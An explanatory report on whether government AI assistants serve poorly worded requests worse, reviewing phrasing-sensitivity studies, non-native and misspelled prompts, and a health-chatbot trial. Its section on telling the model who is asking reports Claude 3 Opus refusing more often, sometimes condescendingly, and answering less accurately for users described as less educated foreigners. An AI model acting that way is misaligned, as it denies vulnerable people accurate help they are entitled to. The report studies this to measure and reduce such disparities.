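# Do government AI assistants favour people who phrase their questions well? How to test for it and reduce it

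## How the wording of a request can change the answer a citizen gets

A government AI assistant is a program that uses official guidance to answer citizens' questions about public services, such as tax, benefits or visas. Citizens ask in their own words and get replies in ordinary sentences. Britain's national assistant, GOV.UK Chat, is an alternative to browsing or searching 80,000 pages, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). People in its user research valued being able to ask "in plain English".

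People in the same circumstances describe them in different words and at different lengths, and they leave out different facts. The *request* is what the citizen types or says (researchers call it a prompt). *Articulacy* is skill in putting a need into words, which includes fluency, vocabulary, order, and knowing which facts matter. If an assistant gives better answers to articulate people than to others with the same entitlement, a public service is treating citizens unequally for a reason unrelated to their legal rights.

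### One need in three wordings

Elena, an invented citizen, is 34 and lives in Leeds with her husband and their two-year-old daughter. She works 20 hours a week in a bakery at £13 an hour, and he earns £30,000 a year. They do not claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and their immigration status is no obstacle. Elena wants help with nursery fees.

Two schemes matter to Elena. One is Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up to what parents pay. Best Start in Life's official page, *Eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare*, requires each parent to expect to earn, on average over the next three months, at least the minimum wage for 16 hours a week. It excludes families in which either parent has an adjusted net income above £100,000 a year. Another official page, *Check if you're eligible*, puts the minimum at £2,643.68 over the three months, and Elena expects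 to earn £3,380. Childcare Choices' *Eligibility* adds that parents cannot combine the scheme with Universal Credit. *Free Childcare for Working Parents* describes the other scheme, which gives children aged nine months to four years 30 free hours a week for 38 weeks a year, again depending on work, income and immigration status. Elena's family qualifies for both.

She could ask using the official terms: "Are we eligible for Tax-Free Childcare and Free Childcare for Working Parents? Our child is two. We are both employed. I expect to earn £3,380 over the next three months, my husband earns £30,000 a year, and we do not receive Universal Credit." An assistant could find the right pages from the scheme names alone, compare her figures with the limits, and tell her that the family appears to qualify for both, subject to immigration status.

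In plain, fluent English she might write: "We both work and we've got a two-year-old. I do 20 hours a week at £13 an hour, my husband makes £30,000, and we're not on Universal Credit. Can we get help with nursery fees?" The facts are the same, but the assistant now has to connect "help with nursery fees" to two schemes she has not named and work out that her earnings of £260 a week are above the minimum of about £203. If it does both, she gets the same answer.

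With little English, Elena might write: "daughter 2 year. me and husband work. goverment pay nursery?" That leaves out what the couple earn and whether they claim benefits. An assistant could list the general conditions and leave her to work out which apply. It could assume ordinary earnings and say yes, which would happen to be right for her but would be wrong for a parent who works eight hours a week. Or it could ask what she and her husband earn before it answers. Of these responses, only this *clarifying question* leads to the answer the fuller wordings received.

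The broken request differs from the others in both grammar and content, and a request can have one problem without the other. A fluent graduate who has never claimed anything may write a faultless sentence that leaves out their income. Elena could add "i work 20 hour, 13 pound hour" and so supply the information required under the rules. Bad grammar alone doesn't excuse a service's operator for a worse answer, but no assistant can settle eligibility without the income.

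### What happens between request and answer

An assistant of this kind relies on a *language model*, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer to a written request. The model repeatedly calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, based on the request and what it has produced so far, and adds a fragment to the answer. No separate step guarantees that Elena's three requests first turn into one common statement of her need, so differences in their wording can change the answer she gets.

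On its own, a language model would answer from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date or about another country, so governments add further steps. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the assistant of that name works, describes a sequence of steps common among systems that answer from official pages.

Software first rejects any request that contains an email address, a phone number or a card number. A language model then sorts the remaining requests by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that official guidance can answer, and the type determines how the assistant responds.

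The next step is *retrieval*, in which the assistant searches official pages for passages on which to base its answer. The British service divides about 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages and stores each as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the request in the same way and looks for the passages closest in meaning. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says this search copes well with varied phrasing, apart from some edge cases, but gives no figures for either.

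The language model then writes an answer from those passages, and a further check screens the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The last stage is the follow-up. The service stores a conversation history, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, so a citizen can carry on over several sessions. Elena could still mention her income at this stage if something prompts her to. Drawing on conversation logs from a system connected to GOV.UK content, Kowalczyk reports in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* that an immediate answer can misinterpret what the person needs and lead to a dead end.

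### Phrasing sensitivity and articulacy advantage

*Phrasing sensitivity* is a system's tendency to answer the same request differently when its wording changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using 2,781 questions from four published tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They had a language model reword each question, removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with randomness in the answers turned off.

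Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, but it changed the verdict on up to 23% of individual questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 52.3% with the original questions and 52.7% when the researchers took its most frequent result across all the wordings. The two scores were close because gains and losses almost cancelled out, even though the verdict differed on 16.5% of the questions.

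The newest models in that experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are well behind current ones, so today's rates may be lower, though they are unlikely to be zero. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies of political and survey questions, in which larger models were generally less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, but all were affected.

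An *articulacy advantage* is a consistent difference in answer quality in favour of people who word the same need more skilfully. An assistant can be sensitive to phrasing without showing this advantage, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 cases, each in a skilled and a clumsy wording that state the same facts. It gets 100 cases right only in the skilled wording and another 100 right only in the clumsy one. Rewording changes the result in 200 cases, a *flip rate* of 20%. But the *directional gap*, the share of cases answered correctly in one wording minus the share answered correctly in the other, is zero. The assistant is equally unreliable for everyone, although a confident reader may be quicker to notice a wrong answer and try again.

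Now suppose a second, steadier assistant gets 60 cases right only in the skilled wording and 10 only in the clumsy one. Its flip rate is 7%, about a third of the first assistant's, but its directional gap is 5 percentage points in favour of skilled writers. A department that compared the two on flip rate alone would buy the one that gives articulate people an advantage.

There is some reason to think that much phrasing sensitivity is random. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier work in which even strong models did substantially worse with the least favourable wordings. Nobody could reliably predict which wordings those would be, so fluent people could not reliably avoid them. Faghih and colleagues' results do not settle the matter, because a language model produced their rewordings by varying structure and tone, and none resembled Elena's broken English.

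Conversely, an articulacy advantage can exist without phrasing sensitivity. An assistant that treated every wording of the same facts identically would still have less information when a request leaves out the person's income. If less articulate people leave out more, they will get worse answers.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The claim that AI assistants favour people who phrase their questions well has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that wording changes answers. The second is that people of different education, literacy and first language word their requests differently. The third is that the resulting errors affect some of these groups more than others.

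The claim that wording changes answers has the strongest support, but the size of the effect in a particular public service is still an open question. Results from trivia and school mathematics questions may not carry over to questions about childcare rules, and searching official pages could reduce or increase the effect of wording.

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence on whether groups differ in their wording. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people and collected 6,482 requests that participants had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper groups. Requests averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 in the upper. The lower group also used slightly more concrete words, and more greetings and thanks. A simple program could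 guess a writer's group from word occurrence alone better than chance, though far from reliably.

This does not fit the idea that less privileged users type too little. Bassignana and colleagues speculate that people of higher status need fewer words because they have a wider vocabulary, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity between the groups. The groups also used chatbots for different tasks, which could explain part of the gap in length. The study provides little evidence about the people of most concern here, because all participants were native English speakers in the UK or the US, recruited through an online survey platform, where adults who struggle to read are probably scarce.

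Even if wording differs between groups and answers change with wording, it does not follow that lower-status users get more wrong answers. Their longer and more concrete requests might contain more of the facts that decide eligibility, in which case higher-status users would get worse answers. Settling the question requires a direct comparison in which writers of known skill make requests based on the same need, and each answer is scored against the correct one.

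### Low literacy, limited proficiency and unfamiliarity with the system

Three difficulties can lead to a poorly worded request. *Low literacy* is difficulty reading and writing everyday text, in a first or later language. *Limited proficiency* is a limited command of the language the service uses, whatever the person's education. The third difficulty is not knowing how the system works, including its rules (for example, that earnings decide childcare support) and how to use the assistant (for example, that one can reply to it and add a fact). A person can have one of these difficulties without the others. A newly arrived surgeon may write poor English but read three other languages easily, and a native speaker who reads slowly may know from years of claims exactly which facts an official will want.

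The best figures on literacy come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran in 2022 and 2023 among people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 31% had low literacy or low numeracy, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* The share was 13% in Japan, 24% in England, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile. For literacy alone, *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)* (Wheater, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% in England and an OECD average of 26%. "Low" means Level 1 or below on the survey's scale. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), adults at Level 1 can follow short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated, and those below it can understand short, simple sentences at most.

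These figures are limited evidence of how well people phrase requests, because the survey tests how well they understand written text without requiring them to write a request. It also leaves out everyone over 65, many of whom will have questions about pensions. In England, only 38% of the people approached took part.

Education is a poor measure of literacy, although the two are strongly linked. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports that 60% of adults with tertiary education reach Level 3 or above, the point at which people can combine information across long or complex texts, compared with 12% of those who did not complete upper secondary school. Four in ten adults with tertiary education therefore fall below that level.

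The 2021 census is the main source on limited English proficiency in England and Wales. *Language, England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2022) reports that 5.1 million people aged three and over had a main language other than English (or Welsh, in Wales). About 80% of them said they spoke English well or very well, 880,000 said they could not speak it well, and 161,000 said they could not speak it at all. The last two groups made up 1.8% of the population. People rated their own speech, and the census did not ask about writing, so the number who would struggle to type a request in English may be higher.

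The two groups overlap only in part. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that in the average country, migrants make up 38% of "struggling readers", the adults with low skills who read slowly and inaccurately, though in Norway and Sweden the share is over 80%. Conversely, some people who don't know the survey language well have advanced qualifications. Of those who could not take part because of language and gave only brief details in one of 43 other languages, 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher, and in Finland and the Netherlands more than half did.

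There is no comparable measure of how familiar people are with the system. The nearest figure is for AI tools in general, which 54% of UK adults say they use, up from 31% a year earlier, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom cited by the Government Digital Service. But using a chatbot at work does not teach anyone the earnings rules for childcare. Official guidance can also treat different problems as one. An Australian government scenario, *Gap in user understanding*, describes a chatbot that fails to recognise diverse accents and offers no easy path for people with low digital literacy, and draws a single lesson about early consultation. Better speech recognition would fix the accent problem but would not help a person who does not know what to ask.

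## What experiments show about fluent and less fluent requests

### The same task in native and non-native English

The most direct way to test whether articulate people get better answers is to give different people the same task, let them word it themselves, and compare the answers. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert et al., 2024) reports such a test with 124 native and non-native speakers of English. Each participant saw a task and the answer a model should give, then wrote a request meant to produce that answer. The tasks came from ten published collections and ranged from multiple-choice questions to paraphrasing a sentence or writing an article to fit a title. The researchers gave the 12,519 requests to five models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Haiku and Sonnet from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, and a small Chinese model, Qwen 1.5.

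Some tasks had an objectively right answer. In another task, participants wrote a food review to match a rating. The model then had to infer the rating, which depends on how a reader interprets the review's tone. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Objective tasks, native | Objective tasks, non-native | Food reviews, native | Food reviews, non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
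| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87% | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 83% | 82% | 75% | 79% |

On the objective tasks, native speakers got slightly more accurate answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was one percentage point lower for non-native speakers. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Sonnet and Qwen, although Sonnet's was too small to show in rounded figures. GPT-4o scored 95% for people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States, and 93% for everyone else.

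On the food reviews, the gap was larger and in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o misjudged a native speaker's review, it guessed too high a rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for non-native speakers. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences. Perhaps fluent writers complain less directly. If so, an assistant that has to recognise a complaint or an urgent problem could make the same mistake.

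All five models also scored higher for non-native speakers when asked to write a text, but the scoring method may explain much of that. The researchers measured how much each text overlapped with what the same model wrote when given the original wording of the task. In the paraphrasing task, non-native speakers had mostly swapped in synonyms and stayed close to the original sentence, while native speakers reworded it more freely. A text with more overlap is not necessarily more useful to the person who asked for it.

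This study tests the claim that errors affect some groups more than others, and it suggests at most a small penalty for people with good English. It can't show what happens to people with limited proficiency, because every participant needed English at secondary-school level or above, and most rated themselves in the top two of the six levels on the standard European scale. It also didn't examine low literacy in a first language.

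The researchers also discarded 162 individual requests that were off-topic, broke the format, gave away the answer or showed that the writer had misunderstood the task. That makes sense in a study of wording, but misunderstanding is one way real citizens end up with bad answers. The participants also had every relevant fact in front of them, unlike people describing their own symptoms or finances.

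### Fluency from very poor to excellent

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested much weaker English. They began with real messages in Chinese from people who wanted a chatbot's help with writing, such as an email, a summary or a story. A language model translated each message into English several times, following instructions that set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of five qualities from a marking scale for learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting). This produced FABLE, a set of 190,911 English variants.

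One message asks for help replying to an email. Its least fluent version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and a more fluent one uses the phrase "Chinese cuisine to classmates". Even the least fluent version includes the word count and both points the reply must cover.

The researchers gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models (models that developers publish for anyone to run), some of them released in 2026. A *model judge*, a language model that marks another model's answers, rated each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers gave the judge a clean translation of the original message instead of the clumsy one, so it could mark how well the reply met the person's need, however the request was worded.

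More fluent requests got better replies. When a request scored one point higher on a single quality, the reply's rating was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, depending on the quality. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size, from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), added about 0.21 points. The rise associated with one extra point on the most influential quality was about two-thirds as large.

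Each effect is modest, but a person with limited proficiency is likely to be weak in several qualities at once. The calculation covered four of the five qualities, because organisation overlapped too much with the others. If the four effects add up and hold across the whole scale, the reply to a request rated lowest on all four would score roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points lower than the reply to one rated highest. This is an extrapolation, and few real requests would be at either extreme on all four. The scores also measure helpfulness and detail, so they can't be converted into a number of wrong answers about benefits.

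Unlike most studies of phrasing sensitivity, FABLE tests both whether wording changes answers and whether the changes favour fluent writers. One reason for caution about the size of the effect is that the model judge's ratings of 100 replies matched people's only moderately (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The content scale also mixes wording with substance. For the lowest level, the translating model was instructed to produce ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", so part of the effect may come from what a request failed to convey. However, people who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for keeping the original meaning, and weak versions kept it about as well as strong ones.

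Real people may not write like these variants. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, point out that most tests of bias against non-standard English rely on artificial or stylised text, so they used transcripts of real conversations. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) compares text from online communities of lower and higher social status with models' imitations of it, and reports that models tend to imitate the higher-status style better. If models imitate less privileged users poorly, a test that uses model-written requests could overstate or understate the penalty.

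Zhou and colleagues also found that replies tended to match the organisation and vocabulary of the request, but not its spelling mistakes. This matching is a drawback for someone who wants help with a job application. For a person with low literacy who asks about a benefit, simpler vocabulary in the reply could be an advantage, even though it is a weakness on the essay scale.

The experiment covered only writing tasks and only the model's first reply. It did not test whether a person with weak English could get an equally good reply by asking again, though the researchers reasonably argue that the extra effort is itself a disadvantage. Results may also differ for questions about official rules, because their answers are right or wrong and an assistant can look them up.

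### Misspelled words do more harm than broken grammar

Content and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) had the largest effects in FABLE. Vocabulary and grammar mattered less, and in a smaller comparison of requests with similar meanings, run on three models, better grammar went with worse replies. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap than word choice and coherence do. They have good evidence that models don't copy spelling mistakes into replies, but mistakes can make a reply less useful without appearing in it, and their own figures suggest that spelling and punctuation affect the quality of replies.

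Experiments in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also support this reading. The researchers added the kinds of errors that learners and hurried users make to translation instructions. Some versions contained misspellings, such as "Tranzlate dhiss". Others used a learner's phrasing, such as "Make this text in" followed by the name of the language. Across six models and three language pairs, misspellings did the most damage, while learners' phrasing had no significant effect.

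In Schmidtová and colleagues' translation experiment, misspelled instructions mainly made the models worse at following directions, for example by adding unwanted text or replying in the wrong language. They had less effect on the translation itself. Switching between four correctly written instructions changed the results more than almost any realistic error did. The researchers did not misspell the passage or the names of the languages, so the experiment did not test errors in the most important facts.

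*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how typos affect models' answers to questions on reading, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. The researchers put a typo in a tenth of the words, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% correct to 81.5% with replaced letters and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With its reasoning setting on high, so that it worked through each problem at length before answering, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% with replaced letters.

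Filler such as "um" and "you know" barely affected the open-weight models in the same study. Qwen 3.5, for example, scored 84.5% on the mathematics questions as written, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped letters. People who hesitate while dictating a request may therefore lose little, provided the software transcribes their words correctly.

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models split text into fragments. A common word is often a single fragment, but a misspelling breaks it into unusual pieces. They suggest that these pieces take up a disproportionate share of the model's processing, at the expense of relevant facts. To separate this from the effect of length, the researchers padded some questions with harmless words until they were as long as the misspelled versions. Results were worse for questions with wrong-key errors than for the padded ones, but not for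 questions with swapped letters, so the evidence for this part of the explanation is mixed.

The sample size for GPT-5.4 was 100, compared with 1,000 for each test of the open-weight models, so a difference of a few points in its results could be chance. In the mathematics test, most failures involved damaged numbers. If a slip turns £13 into £14, no reader could recover the original number, so a wrong answer reflects the wrong information in the request.

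Elena's request in broken English contains one misspelling in ten words, the same rate as in that experiment. On this evidence, "goverment" could do more harm than the missing verbs and articles, although the missing income is more certain to prevent a correct answer than either. Spelling mistakes are also common among native speakers with low literacy, a group that none of these studies recruited. Spelling correction on a phone would fix some mistakes before the request reaches the assistant, but would occasionally insert the wrong word.

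### Telling the model who is asking

The largest disparity between groups in this research comes from an experiment that kept each question's wording the same. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and changed only the biography, describing, for example, a highly educated American or an Iranian with little schooling. They used 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and tested three models from 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

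Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a biography, 94.8% with the biography of a highly educated Iranian, and 69.3% with that of a less educated Iranian. The researchers kept the language of the two biographies very similar, so the stated education is the most likely cause of the drop. GPT-4's score hardly changed, from 96.2% without a biography to 95.4% with that of the less educated Iranian.

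Claude 3 Opus also declined to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. It sometimes told the user that it could not answer confidently given their background, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

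The figures depend heavily on the choice of biography. With a second set of biographies, which described an Iranian man and an Iranian woman with little education, Claude 3 Opus scored about 80% on the science questions, about ten points higher than with the first set.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues show that a model may treat people differently because of the information it has about them, which is a separate problem from favouring people who phrase their questions well. It could still arise in a public service. Benefit rules often depend on facts such as a recent move from abroad, so citizens have to mention them, and a service that stores earlier conversations may build up a biography of each user.

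Reusens and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a note that the writer was a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the objective tasks fell to 63% whether the note was true or false, and some of its replies were in Spanish, French or Indonesian. GPT-4o scored the same with a true note, a false one or none.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models could also infer such traits from the way a person writes. In the study by Reusens and colleagues, GPT models did cite awkward phrasing and grammatical errors when asked to guess whether a writer was native. But without the note, Sonnet scored 87% for both groups, so any silent guess did little harm to people with good English. Such guesses could still harm people whose English is much weaker. Both dramatic results come from the Claude 3 family of 2024, and later models may behave differently.

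### How much of the effect comes from marking

Researchers had reported large effects of wording well before they began comparing groups of users. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), describes two of the best-known results. Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and separators, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent versions of a prompt. Cao and colleagues found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst wordings for a version of Llama 2, then a leading open-weight model.

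Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this reported sensitivity comes from how the tests are marked. Many tests use rigid rules, such as looking for the answer in a fixed format, or comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option without checking what it would actually write. A change in the instructions can lead a model to give the right answer in an unexpected form, which these rules can mark as wrong.

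One study tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the instructions, and marked the answers both by rigid rules and with a model judge. On school science questions, the accuracy of a small model called Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rigid rules, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 versions, a measure of spread, was 28 percentage points under the rigid rules and half a percentage point with the model judge.

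This objection is strong against the most extreme early figures, and it also applies to some of the newer ones. When Reusens and colleagues added the note about non-native speakers, Claude 3 Haiku often explained why one option was better than the other, and the researchers counted any reply that mentioned both options as wrong. Zhu and colleagues took the final answer to each mathematics question from a fixed format. Misspellings can make a model worse at following directions, so some of the losses reported in that study could be correct answers in the wrong format.

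The objection has limits, though. Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions around each question, and they used a language model to write the variations in fluent English. Their results therefore don't apply to clumsy or incomplete requests.

Their own check by human markers also found more instability than their conclusion suggests. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each set, and all 12 versions of the instructions led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions. For the hardest set, graduate-level science, that figure was only 52%.

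Faghih and colleagues avoided much of the marking problem by marking factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and by treating equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. They also had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions, and these people agreed that both wordings meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test. Average accuracy changed little, as Hua and colleagues would predict, but up to 47% of the questions had conflicting results when worded differently.

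So the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A department ranking products needs a stable average, but a citizen asks one question in one wording and needs that answer to be right.

### Changing answers in newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 show the same pattern. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding distracting statements to logic problems changed GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong in 14.8% of cases and from wrong to right in 14.6%. About 29% of answers flipped, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

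Rewording the facts in such problems lowered accuracy more clearly. Reordering them changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them as well, for instance by replacing "Ann is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Ann", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Neither version is more fluent than the other, so this sensitivity to phrasing gives articulate people no obvious advantage.

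*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of its original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 86.6% of the time. Most models handled simple rewording, such as a switch to the passive voice, better than other changes. With GPT-5.4's reasoning setting on high, most of the inconsistency came from questions about quantity words such as "all" and "some", and excluding those questions raised its consistency to 97.7%. Eligibility rules depend on such words. Elena's childcare scheme, for example, requires *each* parent to earn a minimum amount and excludes families in which *either* parent earns too much.

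People also include background that has no bearing on the answer. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed average accuracy by half a point or less for GPT-5.5 and by about two points at most for GPT-5.4, although individual answers still flipped. A long, rambling request may therefore be less of a handicap on average than one with misspelled words or missing facts. However, the experiments added unrelated material to test questions, and a citizen's background story is harder to separate from the facts that matter.

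### Training models to ignore wording

Developers might be able to use training to stop a model from answering equivalent requests differently. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) offer an account of where these differences arise. A model turns a request into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of stages, called layers. Using a standard mathematical approximation, Liu and Chu derive an upper limit on how much the logarithm of the right answer's probability can differ between two wordings. The limit is the distance between the two wordings' lists multiplied by how sensitive the output is to small changes in a list.

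In a model that sorts pictures, pictures in the same category move closer together through most of the layers, which helps the model treat them alike. But in Llama 3.2, a small language model, the distance between equivalent wordings grew from almost zero to about 70 on the researchers' scale, and the limit on how much the answers could differ grew with it. A high limit doesn't prove that the answers do differ, but when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, which supports their explanation. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not hold for the much larger models a government would probably use.

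Sadrieh tried to train models to be less sensitive to wording. The simplest method is to train a model on several wordings of each instruction and average the adjustments to its parameters that the wordings produce. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled out about a fifth of the total adjustment. Sadrieh instead combined the adjustments by following the direction that most wordings produced.

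This nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example in models where training could adjust every parameter, with little loss of overall accuracy. Other methods, including showing the model more wordings, raised accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers more consistent. The thesis tested four models from two families.

Sadrieh also found that one wording was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variation came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples. This is further evidence that much phrasing sensitivity has no consistent direction.

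A model whose results vary less across instruction templates is not necessarily fairer. Sadrieh measured variation across alternative templates but did not compare skilled writers with people who have low literacy or limited language proficiency. To reduce a gap between those groups, developers would probably need to train models on misspelled and fragmentary requests from real people.

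## What happens when people describe their own situation

In most of the experiments described so far, whoever wrote the request already had the relevant facts and only had to word them. People who ask about their own lives must also decide which facts to mention, without knowing which ones the answer depends on. The closest evidence on how well they do this comes from health advice, because patients face the same problem as benefit claimants and researchers can compare the outcome with what experts would have advised.

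### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree course, so participants had to work out what mattered.

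Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. One group chatted with GPT-4o, another with Llama 3, and a third with Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the NHS website. Each group produced 600 responses.

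The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Named by the model, given the full scenario | Mentioned by the model in conversation | Named in the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

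On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

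### Facts that never reached the model

The averages in the table show roughly where accuracy was lost. The share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the conversation, then by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, some in reply to questions from the model, but the other nine never did.

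One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The article describes such cases as user error, which is harsh because patients may not know which symptoms are important. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason.

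Two participants given the scenario of a bleed around the brain sent GPT-4o very similar messages, each describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the difference in advice may be due more to a missing fact than to wording, although Bean and colleagues present it as inconsistency.

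The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it began with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. Some participants corrected such mistakes. For example, when Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms in a scenario about kidney-stone pain, the participant guided it back to the correct conclusion. People who express themselves well may find this easier, and a test that stops at the first reply would miss any such advantage.

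### Answers that people misread

The second, larger loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions. Participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Two seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

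People can also be disadvantaged by difficulty reading the answer, which has little to do with how they phrase the question. Someone with low literacy might dictate a complete request and still miss the one sentence in a long reply that applies to them. An audit that scores only the text of the answer would count that case as a success.

### Education and English

Bean and colleagues asked participants about their education, English fluency, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models. Their article does not report accuracy by education or fluency. It refers to supplementary tables that test whether these characteristics confounded the results, for example whether a better-educated control group could explain the difference between groups. Such a test does not necessarily show whether less educated people lost more by using a chatbot. The researchers have published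 their data, so others may be able to make that comparison.

A breakdown would still leave out many of the people of most concern. Everyone in the trial spoke English, had joined an online research platform and could read a written scenario. They could also borrow the scenario's wording, while a person in pain has to describe it in their own words.

### Exam scores and simulated patients

Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict how well people would do with the models. In one, the researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

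In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

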